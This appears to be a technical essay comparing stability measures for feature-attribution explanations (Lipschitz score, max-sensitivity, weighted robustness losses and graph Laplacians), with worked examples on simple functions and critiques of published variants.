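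The gradient of $10x^2$ is fifty times as stable as the ReLU gradient at −0.001 by the Lipschitz score, but less stable by max-sensitivity, which is 2 for the gradient of $10x^2$ and 1 for the ReLU gradient. Which order matters depends on how the explanations are used. Max-sensitivity gives the relevant order if the input comes from an instrument with an error of up to 0.1, because the attribution for $10x^2$ could be off by 2 and the ReLU attribution by only 1. The Lipschitz order matters more if someone compares the explanations for two records only 0.002 apart. The attribution for $10x^2$ differs by 0.04 between them, which is easy to overlook, while the ReLU attribution may have gone from 0 to 1.

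The two ReLU rows have the same max-sensitivity, although one input is ninety times as far from the kink as the other. When an attribution jumps once by a fixed amount, max-sensitivity is the size of the jump. The Lipschitz score divides that size by the distance to the jump, so it is a better guide to how close the jump is.

The ReLU gradient at −0.09 is more stable on average than the cubic's gradient, 0.05 against 0.30, although it is worse on both maxima. The ReLU explanation does not change at all for 19 neighbours in 20, whereas the cubic's changes for every neighbour, usually by a moderate amount. The ReLU gradient is therefore the better choice for a reader who cares about what typically happens. But an explanation that changed by 0.05 at every neighbour, which hardly anybody would notice, would also score 0.05, so the average alone doesn't distinguish it from the ReLU explanation,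 which changes entirely for one neighbour in 20.

With many features, the average can hide much more. Suppose that the model $10x_1^2$ receives 783 further features that it ignores, so that its input has as many entries as an MNIST digit. The worst neighbour within 0.1 of $x$ still changes the gradient by 2, because it moves $x_1$ by the full 0.1. A random point in a ball with 784 dimensions moves $x_1$ by only about 0.003 on average, since it spreads its distance over all the features. The average sensitivity is about 0.057, a thirty-fifth of the maximum. With one feature it was half the maximum. (Random sampling can miss the steep direction in the same way when it estimates the maximum.)

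An attacker would look for that direction, so the average is a poor measure of security. Subhash and colleagues point out that max-sensitivity suits this setting, since an attacker searches a neighbourhood for the worst change. But the attacker may want something more specific than a large Euclidean change. Subhash and colleagues describe three objectives that Ghorbani and co-workers used in 2017 to attack image explanations. The first lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest, the second raises the total score in a region the attacker chose in advance, and the third moves the explanation's centre of mass as far as possible. Each keeps the maximum over a neighbourhood but replaces the norm with a quantity closer to what a viewer of the image would notice.

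### The effect of the radius

Enlarging the radius $r$ only adds neighbours, so neither the Lipschitz score nor max-sensitivity can fall when $r$ grows. As $r$ shrinks, the Lipschitz score of a smooth explanation function tends to the norm of the Jacobian, while max-sensitivity tends to zero, roughly in proportion to $r$. For the cubic, reducing $r$ from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes the Lipschitz score but lowers max-sensitivity from 0.63 to 0.0603. A max-sensitivity value is therefore almost meaningless without its radius.

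Near a jump, by contrast, max-sensitivity depends on whether the radius is large enough to reach the jump. For the ReLU function at −0.001, max-sensitivity is 1 at every radius above 0.001 and 0 at every smaller one. At −0.09, it is 1 when $r = 0.1$, where some neighbours are affected, and 0 when $r = 0.08$, where none are. If the researcher had chosen 0.08, the explanation at −0.09 would appear perfectly stable on all three scores.

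The choice of radius can also change which explanation looks more stable. The max-sensitivity of the gradient of $10x^2$ is $20r$, which is below the ReLU gradient's score of 1 when $r$ is less than 0.05. At $r = 0.02$ the scores are 0.4 and 1, so the gradient of $10x^2$ is steadier by max-sensitivity as well as by the Lipschitz score. The two measures rank the gradients differently in the table because it uses a radius of 0.1.

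Average sensitivity can rise or fall as the radius grows. Suppose an attribution is 1 between 0.001 and 0.01 to the right of $x$ and 0 everywhere else. With uniformly distributed inputs, the average is 0.45 at $r = 0.01$ and 0.045 at $r = 0.1$. It falls because the larger neighbourhood adds only inputs with the same explanation as $x$.

At a single radius, a jump and a steady slope can have the same max-sensitivity. The gradient of $5x^2$ is $10x$, which changes by 1 between $x$ and a neighbour 0.1 away, so its max-sensitivity is 1, the same as that of the ReLU gradient at −0.001. The average changes are also close, at 0.5 and 0.495. Only the Lipschitz scores, 10 and 1000, separate the two cases, because max-sensitivity measures the size of the largest change but not the distance at which it happens. For the same reason, as Subhash and colleagues note, a limit on max-sensitivity does not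 make an explanation continuous. If the limit is 1, the attribution may still change by 1 at an arbitrarily close neighbour.

Computing max-sensitivity at several radii helps distinguish a slope from a jump. At $r = 0.01$ the gradient of $5x^2$ scores 0.1, while the ReLU gradient still scores 1. As the radius grows, the score of a slope rises in a straight line from zero, while the score of a jump rises in one step and then stays level. No finite set of radii can prove that a jump exists, because a continuous attribution could climb from 0 to 1 between distances of 0.0010 and 0.0011. Such a steep climb would be as bad as a jump for most readers of an explanation.

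### Why the formula has to be printed

Published values of max-sensitivity often come from a variant of the definition. Yeh and colleagues changed it in two ways for their own experiments. They let every pixel vary by up to 0.1, the same kind of box that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, and they scaled each attribution to length 1 before comparing. For each image, they took the largest change over 50 random points, then averaged these values over 50 images.

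When the neighbourhood is a box, the inequality needs a larger factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor rises from 0.1 to 5.5, so max-sensitivity is at most 5.5 times the Euclidean Lipschitz score over the same box.

After scaling, the score can be at most 2, since two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. On CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues report 1.15 for the gradient multiplied by the image, 1.08 for Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for SHAP. Two vectors of length 1 that are 1.15 apart form an angle of about 70 degrees, so these explanations changed direction considerably within the box. Scaling also discards any change in an attribution's overall size. The cubic's gradient, for example, scores 0 because 3 and 3.63 both become 1.

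A more recent paper changes the formula further and keeps the name. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, propose a variant of Integrated Gradients that needs no baseline image. Its path leads from the input towards an input for which the model gives every class the same probability. To test how stable the resulting attributions are, they report a score called "MaxSens", which they credit to Yeh and colleagues. They scale each attribution to length 1, written $\hat E$ below, draw ten perturbations $\delta^{(1)}, \dots, \delta^{(10)}$ with every entry uniform between −0.02 and 0.02, and compute

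$$\mathrm{MaxSens}(x) = \max_{m = 1, \dots, 10} \frac{\|\hat E(x) - \hat E(x + \delta^{(m)})\|}{\|\delta^{(m)}\| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the denominator, this is a local Lipschitz ratio for scaled attributions, estimated from ten random neighbours. The paper's main text describes it as the maximum relative change in the attribution, and only the formula in the appendix shows what the change is relative to.

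The denominator is close to 4.48 for nearly every perturbation, because a standard ResNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours and the perturbation therefore has 150,528 independent entries. This makes the printed scores about 4.5 times smaller than max-sensitivity would be for the same ten draws, and they can't exceed about 0.45. For ResNet-152, Martino and Tschiatschek report a median of 0.138 for their method over 64 images. A reader who mistakes this for a max-sensitivity, which can be as high as 2, will think the explanations hardly change. Multiplying by 4.48 gives 0.62, which corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees.

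Within one network, the division has little effect on the ranking of methods because it shrinks all their scores by nearly the same factor. The new method and Integrated Gradients have medians of 0.0758 and 0.0833 respectively on ResNet-18, and 0.1081 and 0.0381 on Inception-v3. Without the division, the order of the two methods on each network would almost certainly be the same. Martino and Tschiatschek find lower medians for their method on two of six networks and for Integrated Gradients on the other four, and they claim no general advantage in stability.

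Comparisons between networks are less reliable. Inception-v3 usually takes larger images (299 by 299 pixels), so its perturbations have a length of about 5.98. By the printed scores, the new method is slightly more stable on Inception-v3 (0.1081) than on ResNet-50 (0.1139). But multiplying each score by its network's perturbation length gives changes of about 0.65 for Inception-v3 and 0.51 for ResNet-50, so the explanations are more stable on ResNet-50.

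## Averaging explanation differences with similarity weights

Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz score both depend on a radius. A neighbour just inside it counts fully, and one just outside doesn't count at all. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, use a formula without a radius. It compares the attributions at every pair of inputs and weights each comparison by how similar the two inputs are:

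$$\mathcal L(E) = \iint_\Omega \|E(x) - E(x')\|^2\, s(x, x')\, dx\, dx' .$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible inputs, and the double integral runs over all pairs of them. The first factor is the squared Euclidean distance between the two attributions. The second, $s(x, x')$, is the similarity weight, which is normally large for nearby inputs and small for distant ones. The result is one number for the whole explanation function, and a low number means similar inputs tend to get similar explanations.

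For a finite list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the integral becomes a sum. If $w_n$ is the attribution at $x_n$ and $S_{nn'} = s(x_n, x_{n'})$, the sum is

$$\mathcal L(W) = \sum_{n, n'} \|w_n - w_{n'}\|^2\, S_{nn'} .$$

Tadesse and colleagues call both forms a robustness loss because they construct explanations by minimising it. Either form can also score the attributions of any existing method.

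For the cubic $f(x) = x^3$, the gradient attributions at the inputs 1, 1.1 and 2 are 3, 3.63 and 12. The squared differences are 0.40 for the close pair and 81 and 70.1 for the two pairs that include 2. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\Lambda^2)$ as the weight and a bandwidth of $\Lambda = 0.1$, the close pair has a weight of 0.61 and the other two have weights below $10^{-17}$. The sum counts every pair twice, so the loss is 0.48. The attribution at 2 differs from the others by more than 8 but contributes almost nothing to the loss.

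The loss is a total, so its size depends on the size of the dataset. Entering every record twice quadruples it. To get an average, one can divide by the sum of the weights. Doing this for a single input $x$ gives a local score,

$$A_s(x) = \frac{\int \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2\, s(x, x')\, dx'}{\int s(x, x')\, dx'} ,$$

which is the average sensitivity of Bhatt and colleagues with two changes. The probability density around $x$ is now proportional to the similarity weight, and the formula squares each change before averaging. Squaring separates the two explanations that tied at 0.05 on the plain average. The mean squared change is 0.0025 for the one that changes slightly at every neighbour and 0.05 for the one that changes by 1 at one neighbour in 20, so the second now looks twenty times worse.

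The formula measures local stability only if the weights give distant pairs of inputs little influence. In their main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues set every weight to 1, for inputs on a three-dimensional grid between −5 and 5. The sum then equals $2N$ times the sum of the squared distances between the attributions and their mean. This measures how widely the attributions are spread over the dataset, and shuffling them among the inputs would not change it. In the cubic example, equal weights raise the loss from 0.48 to 303, and almost all of it comes from the two distant pairs.

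Tadesse and colleagues found that the noise level of SmoothGrad had no effect on the loss for a model that adds up the cubes of its features. They present this as an example of why findings about local Lipschitz scores may not carry over to other formulas. But the noise shifts every attribution of this model by the same constant, as with the one-feature cubic, so it would not have changed the local Lipschitz score either.

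### Is the Lipschitz score a special case?

In an earlier version of the paper, *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024), Tadesse and colleagues write that Lipschitz local stability is an instance of their formula, with $s$ a function of the squared distance between the inputs. The natural candidate is

$$s(x, x') = \begin{cases} 1 / \|x - x'\|^2 & \text{if } 0 < \|x - x'\| \le r, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

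Each term of the loss is then the square of the ratio in the Lipschitz score of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The claim holds for the individual terms but not for the whole loss, because the loss sums the squared ratios while the score keeps only the largest ratio.

For a smooth attribution of a single feature, averaging the ratios instead of taking their maximum may make little difference. The gradient of the cubic at $x = 1$ has a Lipschitz score of 6.3 for $r = 0.1$, and the root-mean-square ratio over the same neighbourhood is 6.0025. This average divides by the neighbourhood's length, since dividing by the total weight would cancel part of the division by distance. The gap is much larger for the gradient of $\max(0, x)$ at $x = -0.001$, where the Lipschitz score is 1000 and the root-mean-square ratio is 70 for the same $r$.

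No other function of distance would make the claim true. Suppose, for example, that $x$ has four neighbours, all 0.1 away. One explanation method changes its attribution by 0.1 at each of them. Another changes its attribution by 0.2 at one neighbour and not at all at the other three. Any function of distance gives the four neighbours equal weight, and the squared changes add up to 0.04 for both methods, so the pairs that include $x$ contribute equally to the two losses. But the Lipschitz score at $x$ is 1 for the first method and 2 for the second. To reproduce the maximum, $s$ would have to put all its weight on the neighbour with the largest ratio of attribution change to distance, and which neighbour that is depends on the explanation function as well as on the distances.

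The finite sum gives an upper bound on the maximum. A sum of squares is at least as large as its largest term, and each pair appears twice in the loss. With the weights above, the squared Lipschitz score of every input, taken over the data points within $r$, is therefore at most half the loss. If the loss is 2, no input in the dataset has a score above 1. The bound is loose for a large dataset, where thousands of small ratios can add up to a large loss. The integral gives no such bound, because a single neighbour has no effect on it, however large its ratio.

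### From the average to the maximum

Both scores do belong to a common family. Tadesse and colleagues don't describe it, but a power mean, which averages the $p$-th powers of the ratios and then takes the $p$-th root, connects them:

$$M_p(x) = \left( \int \left( \frac{\|E(x') - E(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|} \right)^{p} q(x')\, dx' \right)^{1/p} ,$$

where $q$ is the uniform density on the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. At $p = 1$ this is the mean ratio. At $p = 2$ it is the root-mean-square ratio, which is the local, averaged form of the loss with weights $1/\|x - x'\|^2$. A larger $p$ gives more influence to the largest ratios, so $M_p$ can only rise or stay level, and as $p$ goes to infinity it tends to the Lipschitz score. The one exception is an attribution that misbehaves only at isolated points. The Lipschitz score includes such points, but they have no volume, so every integral ignores them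 and so does the limit.

Leaving out the division by distance gives a second family, which ranges from average sensitivity at $p = 1$ to max-sensitivity. The table shows both for $r = 0.1$.

| Attribution | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 10$ | $p = 100$ | $p \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $x^3$ at 1, divided by distance | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.02 | 6.16 | 6.3 |
| Gradient of $\max(0, x)$ at −0.001, divided by distance | 23 | 70 | 473 | 906 | 1000 |
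| Gradient of $x^3$ at 1, undivided | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Gradient of $\max(0, x)$ at −0.001, undivided | 0.495 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1 |

The first row is almost flat because the cubic's ratio is close to 6 at every neighbour. In the second row, the ratio is 1000 at the nearest input across the kink, 10 at the far edge of the neighbourhood on that side, and zero on the other side. A large gap between the value at $p = 2$ and the maximum indicates that a few neighbours cause most of the instability.

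Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which fills in missing labels from a few known ones, have worked with such a family for years. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of $\ell_p$-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, treat the data points as a graph and look for labels $f_i$ that agree with the known ones and make

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^p\, |f_i - f_j|^p$$

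as small as possible. At $p = 2$ this is a weighted sum of squared differences like the loss of Tadesse and colleagues, and its $p$-th root tends to the largest value of $w_{ij}|f_i - f_j|$ as $p$ grows. If $w_{ij}$ is one over the distance between the points, the limit is the largest ratio.

The similarity weight $S_{nn'}$ must be raised to the power $p$ along with the difference between attributions. If we raised only the difference, then after taking the $p$-th root, a weight of 0.01 would act as a factor of 0.1 at $p = 2$ but 0.955 at $p = 100$. As $p$ grows, the factor for any nonzero weight tends to 1. Gaussian weights are never zero, so the limit would be the largest difference between any two attributions in the dataset, however far apart the inputs are.

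El Alaoui and colleagues also identify a weakness of low exponents in high dimensions. With few known labels and a growing number of unlabelled points, their method gives smooth solutions only for $p \ge d + 1$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $p \le d$, the solution tends to be constant almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each known label. The same reasoning applies to attributions. Suppose an attribution deviates by 1 within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one input and is constant everywhere else. The ratio inside the spike is about $1/\varepsilon$, but the spike's volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$. Its contribution to the average $p$-th power is therefore of order $\varepsilon^{d-p}$ at most, which vanishes as the spike narrows if $p < d$, while the Lipschitz score at the centre grows like $1/\varepsilon$. For images of 784 pixels, averaging squares ($p = 2$) uses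 far too low an exponent to detect such a spike.

### What the averages measure in a small neighbourhood

If $E$ is differentiable, the Lipschitz score tends to the operator norm $\|J\|$ of its Jacobian $J$ as the neighbourhood shrinks, while the averages involve the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Some papers don't specify which norm they mean. Yeh and colleagues suggest some norm of the Jacobian as a natural measure without choosing one. Subhash and colleagues describe the limit of the Lipschitz score as the "$\ell_2$ norm" of the derivative of $E$, which could mean either norm when the derivative is a matrix.

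Tadesse and colleagues don't derive the small-neighbourhood limits of their loss, but they follow from the approximation $E(x + h) \approx E(x) + Jh$. Consider the local score $A_s(x)$ with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\Lambda$. Dividing by the total weight turns the kernel into a probability density, under which the entries of $h$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\Lambda^2$. The change in the $i$-th attribution score is $\sum_j J_{ij} h_j$, and its mean square is $\Lambda^2 \sum_j J_{ij}^2$. Adding up all the attribution scores gives

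$$A_s(x) \approx \Lambda^2 \|J\|_F^2 .$$

For the cubic at $x = 1$ with $\Lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives $0.01 \times 36 = 0.36$, and the exact value is 0.3627. Dividing by the total weight is especially important in high dimensions. For 784 features and the same bandwidth, the unnormalised kernel integrates to about $10^{-471}$, too small for a standard floating-point number.

With the ratio weights, the length of $h$ cancels, and only its direction $u$ remains. The squared ratio is $\|Ju\|^2$. If $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the mean square of each of its $d$ entries is $1/d$, since the squares add up to 1, and the products of different entries average to zero. The mean squared ratio is therefore

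$$M_2(x)^2 \approx \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{d} .$$

For the earlier two-feature function $5x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$, whose Jacobian has diagonal entries 10 and 1, the mean squared ratio is $101/2 = 50.5$. The square root of this mean is about 7.1, while the Lipschitz score is 10.

The gap can be much wider with more features, as in this comparison of gradient explanations for two models with 784 features. The first model, $14x_1^2$, depends on only one feature, and the Jacobian of its gradient has a single non-zero entry, 28. The second model is $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + \dots + x_{784}^2)$, and the Jacobian of its gradient is the identity matrix.

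| Score at any input | Limit | $14x_1^2$ | $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + \dots + x_{784}^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared change, Gaussian weights | $\Lambda^2\|J\|_F^2$ | $784\Lambda^2$ | $784\Lambda^2$ |
| Mean squared ratio | $\|J\|_F^2/d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Lipschitz score | $\|J\|^2$ | 784 | 1 |

The two explanations are equally stable by both averages, but the first explanation can change 28 times as fast as the second when the input moves in the worst direction. This is the largest possible gap for 784 features. The root-mean-square ratio always lies between $\|J\|/\sqrt d$ and $\|J\|$. It equals the lower limit when $J$ has rank one, so that the attribution responds to movement in one direction only, and the upper limit when $J$ stretches all directions equally. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 entries, the lower limit is 1/388 of the Lipschitz score.

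The averages can therefore rank two methods in the opposite order from the Lipschitz score. If a second method's attribution changed at a rate of 2 in every direction, its root-mean-square ratio would be 2, twice that of the gradient of $14x_1^2$, but its Lipschitz score would also be 2, compared with 28 for the gradient. The ranking by average is the relevant one for random measurement noise spread evenly over the features, but not for an attack.

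### Where the data points are

The integral treats all parts of the input space alike, but the finite sum gives more influence to regions with many data points. El Alaoui and colleagues determine how much more. They let the number of points go to infinity first and the bandwidth to zero afterwards. For $p = 2$, the suitably scaled sum then tends to a constant times

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|^2\, \mu(x)^2\, dx ,$$

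where $\mu$ is the density of the data. The constant includes the factor $1/d$ from averaging over directions. An attribution consists of $d$ such functions, one per feature, and applying the theorem to each and adding the results replaces $\|\nabla f\|^2$ with $\|J\|_F^2$.

The density is squared because the loss is computed over pairs, and doubling the number of points in a region quadruples the number of pairs. Unstable explanations for a minority of records can therefore have little effect on the loss. Suppose a dataset consists of two groups too far apart to be neighbours, with 99% of the records in one and 1% in the other. Each group is spread over a region of the same size and shape. Only about one in 9,800 pairs of neighbours belongs to the smaller group. Even if the root-mean-square difference between its explanations were fifty times that of the larger group, it would contribute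 only about a fifth of the total loss. Computing $A_s$ for each record and averaging the results reduces this effect, because the smaller group then has a weight of 1%.

Taking the maximum removes the dependence on density. In El Alaoui and colleagues' theory, the density's influence on the solution shrinks as $p$ grows and disappears at $p = \infty$. They regard this as a defect, and give a one-dimensional example where $p = 2$ predicts labels better because it uses the density. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Lipschitz Learning on Graphs* (2021) also treats it as generally undesirable for semi-supervised learning, and notes that reweighting the graph can restore the density's influence. For explanations, whether it is a defect depends on whether a rare record deserves the same protection as a common one. An auditor looking for people who get unreliable explanations would probably want the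 density to have no influence.

### The dataset as a graph

The finite sum also has a compact matrix form, which makes some of its blind spots easier to see. Let $W$ be the $N \times d$ matrix whose rows are the attributions, and assume that the weights are symmetric, so that $S_{nn'} = S_{n'n}$. (This loses nothing, because the two weights multiply the same squared difference and one can replace both with their average.) Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose $n$-th entry is the total weight $\sum_{n'} S_{nn'}$ of input $n$. Expanding the square gives

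$$\sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'} \left( \|w_n\|^2 + \|w_{n'}\|^2 - 2\, w_n \cdot w_{n'} \right) = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top D W) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top S W) ,$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Hence

$$\mathcal L(W) = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top L W), \qquad L = D - S .$$

The matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian. Each data point is a node in the graph, and $S_{nn'}$ is the strength of the connection between nodes $n$ and $n'$. For the three inputs to the cubic, the only non-negligible connection is between 1 and 1.1, with weight 0.61. The formula gives $2 \times 0.61 \times 0.63^2 = 0.48$, as before.

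If no weight is negative, the loss is zero exactly when the attribution is constant within each connected part of the graph. Two groups of records with no connection between them can have different explanations without adding to the loss, which is reasonable if the model treats the groups differently. A record with no connections adds nothing to the loss whatever its attribution, just as an isolated record scores a perfect 0 under the definitions of Bhatt and colleagues.

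The trace is a sum over the columns of $W$, and each column contains the scores of one feature across the dataset. The loss therefore compares the score for age in one record with the score for age in another, but never with the score for income. Tadesse and colleagues use a separate loss, which they call smoothness, to compare the scores of different features within one attribution, such as neighbouring pixels in an image.

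Each eigenvector of $L$ assigns a number to every data point, and together the eigenvectors can represent any pattern of scores over the dataset. Patterns that vary slowly between strongly connected points have small eigenvalues and add little to the loss, while a pattern that alternates between close neighbours has a large eigenvalue. Two methods whose scores vary equally over the dataset can therefore have very different losses, depending on whether the variation is gradual or happens between similar records. With all weights equal to 1, every pattern except the constant one has the same eigenvalue, $N$, so the loss no longer distinguishes gradual change from abrupt change.

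Tadesse and colleagues use nearly the same identity in a proof, with the inverse of a covariance matrix in place of $L$. The loss then becomes part of the log-probability of an explanation function under a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. This connection makes the loss easier to minimise. It also leads them to weights based on the inverse of a kernel. These weights can be negative, and a negative weight lowers the loss when two explanations differ.

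### The maximum-difference loss

For a fixed list of inputs, Tadesse and colleagues offer a second loss, which replaces the weighted sum over the other inputs with a maximum:

$$\mathcal L_{\max}(W) = \sum_n \max_{n'} \|w_n - w_{n'}\|^2 .$$

This resembles max-sensitivity, and they describe it in terms of neighbouring inputs. But the printed formula has no radius or similarity weight. Its maximum runs over all $n'$, as do the constraints they use to minimise it, so each term is the squared distance from one attribution to the most different attribution in the dataset.

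For the cubic at 1, 1.1 and 2, the three terms are 81, 70.1 and 81. The input 1 has a near neighbour, 1.1, whose attribution differs by only 0.63, but the term for 1 comes from the distant input 2. If we add the input 5, where the gradient is 75, the term for 1 rises from 81 to 5184 and the total rises from 232 to about 19,400, although nothing has changed near any of the original inputs.

A low value of this loss guarantees stability, since attributions that are all alike are also alike at neighbouring inputs. But a high value shows only that explanations differ somewhere in the dataset, and correct explanations of a non-linear model usually do differ. Restricting $n'$ to inputs within a radius $r$ of $x_n$ fixes this. Each term is then the square of max-sensitivity over the data points. For $r = 0.15$, the original three inputs give a total of 0.79, all from the pair 1 and 1.1.

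## Choosing the similarity kernel and the neighbourhood

The maximum-difference loss for the cubic at 1, 1.1 and 2 was 0.79 when neighbours were limited to a radius of 0.15. Increasing the radius to 1 raises the loss to 232, the sum of the largest squared changes for the three inputs (81, 70.1 and 81), although the inputs and attributions are the same. According to a catalogue of explanation metrics kept by the German research centre DFKI, the published stability scores differ mainly in how they define similar inputs.

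### What each kernel does to the score

The gradient attributions for the cubic at five invented data points (0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.5 and 3) are 2.43, 3, 3.63, 6.75 and 27. The table gives the weighted mean squared change $A_s$ at the input 1, where the mean excludes that point.

| Kernel | Weight of 0.9 and 1.1 | Weight of 1.5 | Weight of 3 | Score at 1 | Share due to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, $r = 0.2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0% |
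| Three nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.93 | 0% |
| Gaussian, $\Lambda = 0.1$ | 0.61 | 0.000004 | 0 | 0.36 | 0% |
| Gaussian, $\Lambda = 0.5$ | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.0003 | 3.67 | 2% |
| Gaussian, $\Lambda = 1$ | 0.995 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 30.3 | 86% |
| Inverse squared distance | 100 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 53% |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 148 | 97% |

The highest score is about 400 times the lowest. A hard ball is the easiest kernel to describe, but it cuts off abruptly at its radius. Widening the radius from 0.49 to 0.5 includes the input 1.5 and raises the score from 0.36 to 4.93. A Gaussian kernel increases that input's weight gradually as the kernel widens.

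Defining the neighbourhood as a fixed number of nearest neighbours guarantees that every record has a score. The input 3 has no neighbour within 0.2, but its two nearest neighbours, 1.5 and 1.1, have attributions that differ from its own by 20 and 23. Its bad score reflects how isolated the record is as much as how the explanation behaves near it. The neighbour relation is also one-sided, since 3 is the farthest point from its own nearest neighbour, 1.5.

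Weighting by inverse squared distance gives the closest inputs 400 times the weight of the input 3, but the input 3 still accounts for half the score. Doubling an input's distance divides its weight by four, but if the attribution has a constant slope, it also multiplies the squared change in attribution by four. The two effects cancel, so distant inputs keep their influence unless a cut-off radius removes them.

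### Uniform weights

With every weight equal to 1, as in the main experiments of Tadesse and colleagues, distance drops out and the loss is only a global measure of spread, $2N \sum_n \|w_n - \bar w\|^2$, where $\bar w$ is the mean attribution. Its effect is clearest when one constructs explanations by minimising it. Tadesse and colleagues add it to a faithfulness loss, the squared distance between each attribution $w_n$ and the model's gradient $g_n$. If the two losses have trade-off weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_F$, the best attributions are

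$$w_n = \bar g + \frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F + 2N\lambda_R}\,(g_n - \bar g) .$$

Every attribution moves towards the mean gradient by the same proportion, whether or not it was already close to those of its neighbours. In the five-point example the mean gradient is 8.56, so if the proportion is one half, the attributions at 1 and 1.1 rise from 3 and 3.63 to 5.78 and 6.10. These two were already close to each other, and both are now far too large. Most of the error comes from the input 3, without which the attribution at 1 would be 3.48.

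The factor $2N$ also makes the trade-off weights hard to interpret. The main experiments used a grid of a million points. With the formula as printed, equal trade-off weights would shrink each attribution's deviation from the mean to a two-millionth of its original size, so the implementation presumably rescales the losses.

A global measure suits some purposes. Tadesse and colleagues suggest that explanations that capture global trends may be more useful than those faithful to local variation for people who extrapolate a model's behaviour to new cases. But a low value on a global measure is weak evidence of whether two similar patients get similar explanations.

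### Bandwidth

The bandwidth $\Lambda$ of a Gaussian kernel sets how quickly the weight of a pair of inputs falls with distance. If it is too small, almost all pairs have negligible weight. At $\Lambda = 0.01$, two inputs 0.1 apart have a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and the unnormalised loss is practically zero for any explanation method. Dividing by the total weight prevents this misleadingly low loss, but the score then depends on very few comparisons. For an input at 1 with neighbours at 0.9 and 1.1, moving the first neighbour to 0.91 makes it outweigh the second by about 13,000 to 1.

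If the bandwidth is too large, the Gaussian weights become nearly uniform. Minimising the loss then forces the explanations of distant inputs to agree, which causes the distortion described above. In the table, raising $\Lambda$ from $0.5$ to $1$ is enough to make the input 3 dominate.

A standard statistic helps to detect both problems. The effective number of neighbours is

$$n_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\big(\sum_{x'} s(x, x')\big)^2}{\sum_{x'} s(x, x')^2} .$$

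It equals $k$ if $k$ neighbours share the weight equally. When it is close to 1, a single neighbour has nearly all the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on one comparison. When it is close to the size of the dataset, the kernel gives near and far points almost the same weight.

The bandwidth also determines how large a neighbourhood around $x$ is needed. Tadesse and colleagues tested this for one-feature models with $\Lambda = 0.25$. They built explanations from 100 points, spread either over the whole interval from −10 to 10 or over a range $R$ on each side of the input, and compared them with explanations built from 1,000 points. Local points gave a smaller error once $R$ was at least about as large as $\Lambda$, and the advantage faded as $R$ grew further. With $R$ much smaller than $\Lambda$, local points did worse because they missed inputs that are still similar to $x$ under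 the kernel.

### Weights from an inverse kernel

Tadesse and colleagues also use weights that can be negative. They need explanations at inputs that were not in the original list, so they use a Gaussian process, whose kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between a random function's values at two inputs. These covariances form a matrix $K$ for a list of inputs, and the log-probability of a column $w$ of attribution scores is $-\tfrac12 w^\top K^{-1} w$ plus a constant. A quadratic expression like this can be written as a weighted sum of squared differences if each row of its matrix sums to zero, and the weights are then minus the matrix's entries. Giving the process an unknown mean replaces $K^{-1}$ with a corrected matrix that has this property, which is why Tadesse and colleagues set $s = -k^{-1}$.

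They then treat the model's gradients as noisy observations of an unknown explanation function. The most probable function, given those observations, balances faithfulness against stability. For one feature, a prior mean of zero and noise of variance $\varsigma^2$, its value at any new input $x_*$ is

$$E(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \varsigma^2 I)^{-1} g ,$$

where $k_*$ contains the kernel values between $x_*$ and the listed inputs, and $g$ contains the gradients there. After one matrix inversion, each further explanation is cheap and consistent with the others.

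Three inputs at 0, 1 and 2 with $\Lambda = 1$ show what these weights look like. The Gaussian kernel gives

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.61 & 0.14 \\ 0.61 & 1 & 0.61 \\ 0.14 & 0.61 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.83 & -1.52 & 0.67 \\ -1.52 & 2.84 & -1.52 \\ 0.67 & -1.52 & 1.83 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adjacent inputs therefore have a weight of +1.52, and the far pair, 0 and 2, has a weight of −0.67. The diagonal doesn't matter, because an attribution never differs from itself. A larger difference between the attributions at 0 and 2 lowers the loss, so these weights are not similarities in the ordinary sense.

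The negative weight makes sense for smooth functions. If the attribution decreases between 0 and 1, a smooth function will probably keep decreasing, so once the middle value is known, the two ends should lie on opposite sides of it. The table compares a steady trend with a zigzag with steps of the same size.

| Weights | Adjacent pair | Far pair | Loss for 0, 1, 2 | Loss for 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
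| Gaussian kernel | 0.61 | 0.14 | 3.51 | 2.43 |
| Minus the inverse kernel | 1.52 | −0.67 | 0.69 | 6.07 |
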